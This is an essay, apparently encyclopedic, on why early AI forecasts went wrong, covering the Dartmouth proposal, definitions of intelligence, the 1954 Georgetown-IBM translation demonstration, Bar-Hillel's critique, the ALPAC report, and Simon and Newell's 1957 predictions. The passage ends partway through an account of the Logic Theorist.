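# Assumed know-how, smooth progress and the meaning of "intelligence" in forecasts of AI

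## Three things a forecast of AI can take for granted

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what machines will be able to do and, usually, by when. Computer scientists, philosophers, company founders and journalists have made such claims since the 1950s. Some expected machines to match people within a generation, others said such machines were impossible, and many on both sides were more confident than later events justified. Over-optimistic forecasters tend to leave the same three gaps. They credit researchers with more know-how, meaning practical knowledge of how to build a working system, than anyone has. They assume that progress will continue smoothly along its present path, without stalling, depending on an idea nobody has had yet, or needing more resources for each step. They also leave "intelligence" undefined, so nobody can check whether a machine has achieved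 it.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, has all three gaps in its opening paragraph. It proposed that ten people spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They would work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer.

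The conjecture is about what is possible in principle, but the timetable depends on knowing how to do it. A summer is enough only if the work doesn't turn out to need an idea that nobody has yet. The proposers also gave no test for intelligence or for a significant advance.

Later in the proposal, they wrote more frankly that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the speed or memory of computers. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples. They said that networks of artificial neurons needed more theory, and they called their guess that creativity is orderly thinking plus some guided randomness "clearly incomplete". The proposers recognized many of these gaps individually but did not allow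 for them in their schedule.

Their funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, was less enthusiastic. McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months, and Robert Morison, one of the foundation's directors, offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a letter quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison explained that his colleagues still found mathematical models of thought hard to grasp, and that this suggested "a modest gamble".

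Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that an observer in 1955 should have rated the proposal highly, and that it is wrong to put it down to naivety. John McCarthy worked on the mathematics of thought. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. These four were as close to experts as anyone could be on a machine that did not yet exist. They had also broken the problem into parts, and they knew, for instance, that trying every possible answer in turn is far too slow.

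Armstrong and colleagues attribute the proposers' confidence to their record of making simple models of complicated problems and then improving them. Computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nothing in 1955 showed that parsing English would be far harder than such calculations. On this analysis, ordinary words like "abstraction" misled the proposers. They understood these words informally, could capture a bit of that understanding in a formal model, and inferred that the rest would follow.

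That diagnosis is in tension with the same paper's advice that experts forecast better when they decompose a problem. The Dartmouth plan was well decomposed, but that didn't help much, probably because "creativity" and "self-improvement" are no better understood than "intelligence". Decomposing a problem doesn't improve the estimate if the parts are as vague as the whole.

### Know-how, and what people cannot put into words

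A person can be right that a machine could one day do a task and still have no idea how to build that machine. Forecasters go from believing such a machine is possible to assuming people know how to build it, partly because of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use without being able to state it as rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), observing that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists, for example, can't say what they do with the handlebars to stay upright.

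A programmer who must write out every rule can easily overlook tacit skill, because people use it without noticing, yet it is the hardest part of the job. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) gives the example of the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers built these programs from rules that human specialists supplied, and the programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the rules left out background knowledge the specialists relied on. Mitchell also quotes Minsky, who had recognized the problem by 1980: "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The roboticist Hans Moravec drew the practical conclusion, now called Moravec's paradox, that it is comparatively easy to make machines play checkers like an adult and very hard to make them see and move like a one-year-old. In his account, conscious reasoning is a thin layer on top of sensory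 and motor skills that took a billion years to evolve.

So introspection is a poor guide to how much work remains. It makes vision look easy and chess look hard.

Critics of AI have sometimes taken this argument too far. Tacit knowledge is an obstacle for a programmer who has to state the rules, but not obviously for a system that learns from examples, since nobody has to state anything. Deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data) became known for its success at perception, where written rules had done badly. Mitchell's complaint is different, namely that these systems often learn statistical shortcuts that give the right answer on familiar data and fail elsewhere.

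Armstrong and colleagues offer a more general way to ask how much know-how is missing. They separate *grind* from *insight*. Grind is work that people can schedule because they know what to do and will finish it given enough money and hours. Insight is a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Their extreme example of grind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The work of many engineers averages out into a fairly predictable curve. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. It is hard to see how anyone could predict the year it will be proved.

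Most forecasts built on Moore's law treat AI as grind, assuming that once computers are powerful enough, people will work out the rest. But the physicist David Deutsch has insisted that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues do not settle which view is right, and they add that the difference between grind and new understanding is one of degree. They say that a forecaster who models AI as grind must first make the case that grind is enough. They think only a few have done so convincingly, among them the proponents of whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain and run the scan as a simulation. That plan at least breaks down into steps whose cost could be estimated.

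### Smooth progress, and where it can break

In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration for technology, generalising from the rate at which coal extraction had been doubling. By 1909 he had extended the law to thought itself, and he concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat his forecast as an early ancestor of today's. The trend in coal was real, but Adams went wrong in the assumptions he needed to extend it to thought.

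"Progress in AI" runs together at least three processes, and each can stall while the others move.

- *Research.* Scientists get a machine to do something new. The usual threat here is rising cost. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, whose figures suggest that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. That need not slow a field down so long as spending rises to compensate, but it does mean that a steady curve may be getting more expensive to keep up.
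- *From prototype to reliable product.* A demonstration has to work once, on a good day. A product has to cope with the long tail, the large number of rare situations that together decide whether anyone can depend on it. Several companies named 2020 as the year they would bring self-driving cars to market; by 2021, Mitchell notes, no such prediction had come true.
- *From product to wide use.* Buyers, regulators and habits set the pace, and a working machine can wait years for customers.

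Sceptics extrapolate too. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that growth usually follows an S-curve and levels off, fitted such a curve to early internet adoption and in 2005 expected it to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his number notional, but he too had assumed a smooth curve, because he took an early slowdown in adoption as the start of the levelling off.

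Fisher and Severini reduce the question to how fast bottlenecks (B) grow relative to the innovations that clear them (I). If B grows faster than I, each new idea takes more effort than the last and progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. If I grows faster, each innovation makes the next one easier and growth becomes self-reinforcing, which people call the singularity. The scheme can sort beliefs about progress but can't measure it, since nobody has a unit for counting bottlenecks. A forecaster who uses it still has to choose among the three cases.

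As a rough test of any argument from a trend, Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They apply it to an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and uses their spacing to date the next one. With less coal in Europe, or a different climate, the dates would have shifted a lot, so the spacing looks like an accident. Moore's law does better, because it is hard to think of one event that would have broken it as long as technological civilisation (and perhaps free markets) carried on. But passing the test supports only the trend itself, not the separate claim that more transistors will eventually amount to intelligence.

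### What would count as intelligence

An operational definition gives a test that anyone could use to tell whether the target has been reached. Alan Turing proposed one in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The test's great merit is that people can run it. The result depends only on how the machine behaves in the conversation, not on its internal workings or anything else it can do.

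Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went for generality instead. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined the intelligence $\Upsilon$ of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, meaning any computable setting in which the agent acts and receives rewards, and $E$ is the set of all of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so it measures how complicated the environment is. The agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments, with the weight halved for each extra bit of complexity, so an agent scores well by doing well in many environments, with simple ones counting most. The definition is exact, but it can't be used directly to measure an agent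 because no procedure can compute $K$ in general.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task by building in prior knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns limited prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for. Alongside this definition he published ARC, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems) made of small visual puzzles.

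A thought experiment shows how much these definitions of intelligence differ. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next line. The table would be far too big to build, but a machine that had it would pass Turing's test. On Chollet's definition it would have practically no intelligence, because its makers did all the work in advance and it learns nothing. It would also do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives complicated environments little weight. A human being is a very complicated environment, so being able to talk to one adds almost nothing to the score. A modest learning program that can't hold a conversation but copes with many simple environments could easily score higher.

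"Machines will be as intelligent as people by 2040" could therefore turn out true under one meaning of "intelligent" and false under another. A more ordinary version of this problem is already common. Mitchell describes systems whose better-than-human scores on benchmarks such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset were followed by headlines saying that computers read better than people. The systems had beaten people on that dataset, often by using shortcuts, but nobody had tested reading in general.

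### Why capable people keep doing this

Mitchell's explanation is that researchers share four mistaken intuitions, and her fallacies line up fairly well with the gaps.

She first criticizes the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards general AI, a habit the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. The fallacy applies the smoothness assumption to a single result. She then criticizes the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines. This belief, which Moravec's paradox contradicts, leads forecasters to overrate know-how.

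The next fallacy is the use of "wishful mnemonics", a term from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers labelled parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He suggested renaming such a routine G0034 to see whether anybody still believed that it understood something. The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites work on embodied cognition, which holds that human thought is inseparable from perception, movement and emotion, and she doubts that matching the brain's computing power and then adding software would be enough.

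The paper soon drew objections. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, on the forum LessWrong, grants that the first-step fallacy is real but denies that narrow successes stay narrow. DeepMind extended the family of techniques behind its Go program to build MuZero, which also plays Atari games. The reviewer also thinks that GPT-3 was already somewhat general and that machine learning researchers had long since absorbed Moravec's paradox. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, commenting in April 2021 on a forum post about the paper, adds that the paradox can also be a reason for optimism, because if chess and Go turned out to be easy, mathematics and physics might be too. Another reader answered that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics is open-ended.

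Both critics think the fallacy about the brain is the weakest. Ngo calls embodied cognition a slippery concept, since some AI systems already combine images with text and others perceive and act. The reviewer argues that if the body contributes to thinking, this might multiply the computing power needed by two, ten or a hundred, which makes no difference in the long run. Human reasoning may well be bound up with emotion and bias, but that doesn't mean a machine's has to be.

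The critics have the stronger argument on this last point, because describing how people think doesn't show that theirs is the only way to be intelligent. But the factor-of-a-hundred reply doesn't address Mitchell's claim that people build their concepts out of bodily experience, which is about learning rather than processing power. A commenter under the review made a stronger case for her view than she did, arguing that a body lets a learner experiment by trying different actions and seeing what causes what.

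A more basic limit is that identifying any of the four fallacies shows only that an argument is bad, and its conclusion may still be true. It also doesn't give a date for advanced AI. One reader of the forum post complained that he could not tell whether sceptics like Mitchell expected advanced AI later or sooner than the people who had published numbers.

Fisher and Severini instead attribute the disagreement to beliefs about history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks) to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that both camps have to answer three questions, openly or not. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would anyone recognise it? How far ahead is it sensible to predict technology? Will growth accelerate, hold steady or stagnate?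 In their view, the answers are "not liable to scientific proof", so people who know the same technical facts can keep disagreeing for decades.

They also describe how such beliefs can become hidden. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom declined to base his case on laws of accelerating progress and relied on surveys of experts instead. But if the experts had already accepted those laws, the surveys recorded an assumption as if it were data.

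Fisher and Severini conclude from this that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden, since they must show that machine intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that past patterns will hold and that progress will be exponential. The last requirement looks too strong, because a forecaster who thinks AGI is only a few steps away doesn't need progress to be exponential. The main question is then how far away AGI is, which is partly a technical matter. Their argument applies most strongly to forecasts that span decades or centuries. A claim that a particular system will pass a particular test within two years depends much less on a philosophy of history and can soon be checked.

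### How to judge an old forecast

Readers of old forecasts already know how things turned out, and this distorts how they read them. Hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff documented in 1975, is the tendency to feel that past events were inevitable and that people should have seen them coming. It also affects forecasters, who misremember their own failed predictions as correct. Armstrong and colleagues draw two rules from this. Readers should go by the forecast's original wording, ignoring the author's later clarifications, and they should assess the claim against what people knew at the time.

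Two more checks are whether the forecast gives a date and whether it says exactly what will happen. Some forecasts have a date but no clear target. Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who expects an "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to study the paper carefully to find out what would count as one. Sweeping negative claims should also be checked for exactly what they rule out. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical theorem that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

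By these standards, the Dartmouth proposal is better than its reputation. The proposers promised only a significant advance on one or more of their tasks by the end of a summer, and they did not define "significant". The prediction therefore has a date but hardly any target, which makes it vague and difficult to prove wrong. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions "very wrong" because every task was much harder than the proposers claimed. That criticism fits the timetable, which makes the tasks seem easy, better than it fits the proposal's wording.

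A reader of Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), an online version of the same analysis, pointed out that the proposal states a scope, a number of people and a schedule, so it resembles an estimate for an ambitious project more than a long-range prophecy. The fair comparison is with other projects that had unknown problems to solve. People who plan such projects often fit their estimates to the deadline and budget instead of basing them on the risks.

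A forecast judged by the knowledge of its time can be reasonable but wrong, or poorly supported but right. Armstrong and colleagues compare the Dartmouth group with Dreyfus, who attacked the field in 1965 with no background in it, and whose criticisms proved more accurate. They do not think a careful reader in 1965 had strong grounds to believe him. Such a reader could have been less certain of the experts and watched whether the pattern Dreyfus described, early success followed by unexpected difficulty, kept recurring.

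## Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations of them. The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page the next day. Most readers had never heard of a computer doing anything but arithmetic. The organizers said that working translation was three to five years away.

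The historian John Hutchins reconstructs the system from its makers' accounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute and had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, started the project. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic but left persuaded that an experiment "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications" would achieve more than further theory. His colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

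### Six rules and 250 words

The dictionary had 250 entries, each a Russian word, stem or ending, and no entry had more than two English equivalents. The program had six rules. Hutchins counts about 61 different sentences, mostly on organic chemistry ("Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes"), with about a dozen on general subjects. Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences carefully and put only the words they needed in the dictionary.

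Entries also carried up to three code numbers. The first selected a rule, and the others were marks for the rules to find on neighbouring words. Depending on what it found, the program took the first or second English equivalent and either kept the word order or reversed it. One sentence that IBM's press release highlighted was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program went through it like this:

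| Russian piece | English choices | What the program checked | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | nothing, as there is one choice | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | the ending -a has code 222, so take the second | angle |
| -a | of / (blank) | no code 23 just before, so take the first and reverse the order | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | nothing | is determined |
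| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | code 25 appears in the next word, so take the second | the relation |
| -yem | by | no code 23 just before, so reverse the order | by the relation |
| dlyin-, -i | length; of | the same | of length |
| dug-, -yi | arc; of | the same | of arc |
| k | to / for | radyius- has code 221, so take the first | to |
| radyius-, -u | radius; to / (blank) | k has code 23, so leave the ending blank | radius |

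The printed result was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

Newsweek and the New York Herald Tribune both explained how the machine had chosen "angle" over "coal". But Hutchins points out that *ugl-* is shared by two Russian words, and in this grammatical form one ends in -a and the other in -ya. The program could distinguish them by spelling, without any information about what the sentence meant. Garvin left out other difficulties. For example, he entered verb forms whole, so the program never had to analyse a Russian verb.

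### "Five, perhaps three, years"

In IBM's press release, Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. Cuthbert Hurd, who led IBM's side, said the company would now design a special translating machine that would be ready in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic part.

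The forecast has a date, but "important functional areas" is vague, and Dostert gave no standard of quality. He was more specific about the work involved, telling reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is eighty times the vocabulary of the demonstration with about seventeen times as many rules. Hutchins doubts that anyone can now tell how confident Dostert was in this guess. The demonstration couldn't support it, because testing one small vocabulary doesn't show how fast the number of rules grows with the vocabulary.

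Garvin's codes scaled badly. They worked because he knew every sentence the program would have to translate. The Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", so he attached a code to *nauka* (science) that made the program print "science of". With a dictionary of 20,000 words, somebody has to make such decisions for thousands of nouns and for every preposition, and a code that fixes one sentence may spoil another. New texts also bring new meanings for words already in the dictionary. The choices within a sentence multiply, so four words with three possible translations each give $3^4 = 81$ versions.

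More rules might have solved some of these problems, but the field's most influential critic argued that no set of rules about words could solve them all.

### The box in the pen

MIT hired the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to study the prospects of machine translation, the first such appointment anywhere, and he convened the conference that won Dostert over. He was never very hopeful about translating literature by machine. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) listed what a good translation of a novel demands, including imagination and creative ability. *Translation Trouble*, a report in Time, described him as giving up on literary works and aiming at technical prose instead. *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959) told the US Office of Naval Research that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable goal in general.

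His best-known argument is in an appendix to the published version (Bar-Hillel, 1960), titled *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. The example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a little boy called John has been looking for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play, and that the target language has a different word for each, so the translator has to choose between them.

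Grammar doesn't help, since both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. The nearby words don't help either, although the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel thought this worked only for intelligent readers. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that relied on which words occur together would choose the writing instrument both times and get the second sentence wrong.

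Human readers know roughly how big things are, so they can choose the correct meaning of "pen": a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. Nobody had given a computer this knowledge of sizes.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine this knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

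That example undermines his argument, because people infer those facts from the first one rather than storing them separately. Their infinite number is therefore no obstacle to a machine that can make inferences. Bar-Hillel conceded that one could imagine such a machine, but objected that nobody had seriously proposed how to build one. That is a good reason to expect no solution soon, but not to rule one out forever.

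He nevertheless drew a much stronger conclusion about the sentence than about the practical goal. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could identify the right meaning in the sentence, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example. He claimed only that the practical goal, translation as good as a qualified human's with no human involved, was out of the question "for the foreseeable future". Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of such translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts.

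He wanted a partly automatic system in which a human post-editor corrects the output, and thought the pursuit of full automation was delaying it. He admitted that a whole scientific article might not contain any sentences like his example. But he argued, in an early version of the long-tail problem, that as long as such sentences occur sometimes, somebody has to check the output.

### When a first step is evidence

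Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept thinking they were close to succeeding. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program narrows these down to about eighty, it seems to have done nearly all the work. But roughly eighty remain when four words still have three translations each, and the easy methods couldn't resolve those words. He estimated that in a scientific article, at least five or six words per sentence actually remained unresolved. Borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, he called the mistake the "80% fallacy", since the last 20% takes many times the effort of the first 80%.

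Bar-Hillel later applied the point to all of AI in a talk to computer scientists, quoted in Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to believe that only technical work remains. This is the first-step fallacy, because the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well.

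Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous in questioning only how much effort further progress would take. He argued that calling a result a first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of that kind would eventually reach the goal, and that the steps might even lead in the opposite direction. Decades later, he compared the error to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by continuing.

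Early successes are sometimes good evidence of later progress, though. Dostert called his demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. Their longest flight that month lasted less than a minute, but by October 1905 they had made one of 24 miles. The first flight was a good sign of longer ones because the Wrights had flown in real wind and had already dealt with the hardest part, controlling the machine. After that, they mostly had to improve the same design.

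The translation program had handled only sentences that its makers picked, and it rarely had to do the hardest part, choosing between meanings that share a spelling. A better trial would have used the same 250 words in sentences written by an outsider. Or the team could have doubled the vocabulary and counted the new rules and codes this required. An early success is evidence about later stages if the trial includes some of their difficulties, or at least shows how the work grows from one stage to the next.

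### What ALPAC found

By 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first automatic dictionaries, broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique. Oettinger (1963) blamed "overzealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the earlier hopes. In April 1964 he joined the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a US National Academy of Sciences committee that was to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on their translation research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it.

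*Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) gives two possible grounds for funding machine translation research. The work could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or better performance. The report concludes that the agencies' motive had been mainly practical, and it judges the work by that standard.

The ALPAC report found more translators than work. About 500 translators were looking for jobs through the Washington employment office, which had no requests for full-time translators. In one survey of physics abstracts, 76% of the papers were already in English, and studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

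Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, sets out the committee's findings on quality, speed and cost. Readers could decipher most unedited machine output, but it was sometimes wrong or misleading, and it took about twice as long to read as a good human translation. Every reader loses that extra time, whereas an agency pays a translator once, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The US Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because of post-editing (correcting the output) and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. Georgetown's own project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, eight years after the demonstration, but it needed post-editors, and the result was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation.

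The evidence on post-editing was more mixed than ALPAC made it sound. Of 22 translators who tried it, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier, and six saw no difference. ALPAC quoted at length from one translator who disliked it.

The committee also printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside recent output from four systems, and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. Hutchins objects that this compares general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with a program built to translate exactly those sentences. He is right that this is an unfair measure of a decade's progress, but the comparison does show how little anyone could have learned from the demonstration. Pierce drew the same lesson when he wrote that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

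ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended money for tools to help human translators, and Pierce separately asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Titus (1967) reported that bitter debate followed. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. Substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years.

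The report probably gets too much credit or blame for this. Hutchins notes that projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before it appeared, and that Georgetown had received no funding after 1963, while the University of Texas carried on until 1975. He also thinks the famous figure of $20 million spent on machine translation is too high, because it includes computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. He estimates $12 to $13 million.

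His main objection is that ALPAC looked only at how US agencies dealt with Russian documents. It ignored commerce, industry and every other language, and it set aside the case for long-term research at the start. The report was sound advice to three agencies about their budgets, but the public and many scientists took it as a verdict on whether machines could ever translate usefully, which the committee had not investigated. The report printed output from four systems, one of which was a forerunner of Systran. The US Air Force was using Systran by 1970, and the European Commission adopted it later in the decade. Many of its users wanted a rough version quickly, and ALPAC tended to undervalue that demand because it compared machine output with polished human translation.

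### What later systems did to Bar-Hillel's claim

In 1972, Dreyfus took the failure of translation as a pattern for AI in general and wrote that "the horizon seems to be receding at an accelerating rate". He too was extrapolating, on the assumption that researchers would keep writing rules.

In the late 1980s a group at IBM stopped doing so. Peter Brown and his colleagues used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from them how often words and phrases correspond. To translate a French sentence $f$, their system looked for the English sentence $e$ that maximises

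$$P(e) \times P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor is how probable $e$ is as a piece of English, and the second is how probable $f$ is as its French translation. Nobody had to code the prepositions by hand. The approach would not have appealed to Bar-Hillel, who had included a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics" in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). But systems of this kind mostly used short stretches of text, so they had little chance of correctly translating "The box was in the pen".

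In 2016 Google began using neural networks for its translation service, and these could take account of whole sentences. Large language models were then also trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, most of it not translations. This text contains a great deal about toys, boxes and playpens, and a model that learns to predict words in it picks up much of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought someone would have to write down.

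His own sentence is now a poor test because so many textbooks reprint it. The Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, are a better one. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to decide what "it" refers to. So does a translator into French, where "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine. As with the pen, the answer depends on relative size. By 2019 the best language models got more than 90% of the schemas right. Some critics attributed part of that score to accidental clues in the wording, but the models of 2025 and 2026 usually handle new sentences of this sort too, including variations on the box and the pen.

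Bar-Hillel was wrong about the limit. "No imaginable program" was false, and so was "never approach", at least for technical and news texts in widely used languages. He was right that looking at more of the surrounding words isn't enough without knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply that knowledge fact by fact. He was also right about the method and the decade, and anyone who planned around his "foreseeable future" in 1960 would have been well served for the rest of their career.

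Machine translation still fails in some cases. The 2024 findings of the field's main annual competition carry the subtitle *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. Quality drops for languages with little written material, and long documents leave more room for inconsistent names, terms and tone. Sometimes the source text lacks information that the translation needs. If an English letter mentions "my cousin" without indicating the cousin's sex, even a human translator would have to ask whether to write *cousin* or *cousine* in French.

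Bar-Hillel's argument that machine translation needs a human post-editor has held up better than his argument that fully automatic, high-quality translation is impossible. He warned that the most dangerous errors are those that make sense, because a post-editor has no reason to suspect them. Modern systems produce such fluent text that most of their errors are of this kind, so contracts and medical instructions still need a checker who can read the original.

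## Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations researchers used mathematics to schedule factories and production lines, and Simon told them that computers would soon handle the kind of problem that managers solve by judgment. He had prepared the address with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

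- *Chess.* A digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- *Mathematics.* A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- *Music.* A digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- *Psychology.* Most theories in the subject would "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

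All four predictions had a deadline of November 1967. The chess prediction also had a clear target, because the world champion is publicly known. Whether the other three came true depended on what people would call "important", "considerable" or a statement about programs.

Simon also claimed, more broadly, that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people do.

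Simon meant "think", "learn" and "create" more narrowly than they sound. In the extracts reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, his example of learning is a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and his example of creating is a program that finds proofs in logic. He said the latter performed the "creative" and "intuitive" activities of a scientist, and the quotation marks are his. On this usage, a machine thinks if it does something that people would call thinking in a person, however small the task. Simon and Newell disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, preferred "complex information processing". That name describes what they had built more accurately.

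### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

The proof-finding program was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. It worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which are useful. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) estimated in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that their best method for trying every possibility would take hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes.

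The Logic Theorist was faster because it used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but can miss the answer. As Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, recount, Newell had become fascinated by heuristics as a student of the mathematician George Polya. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, and it tried substitutions only in known theorems that resembled the target, which left about a tenth of them. Its search for a proof of "p implies p" included these steps:

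1. It looked for a known theorem that would turn into "p implies p" after a change of variables, and found none.
2. It looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", since proving A would then be enough. It found one, but there A was just p. As p can be any statement, true or false, nobody can prove it, and this was a dead end.
3. It looked for a stepping stone. It already had "p implies (p or p)", so it only needed "(p or p) implies p".
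4. It applied the first method to this new problem and found that "(p or p) implies p" was one of its axioms, which completed the proof.

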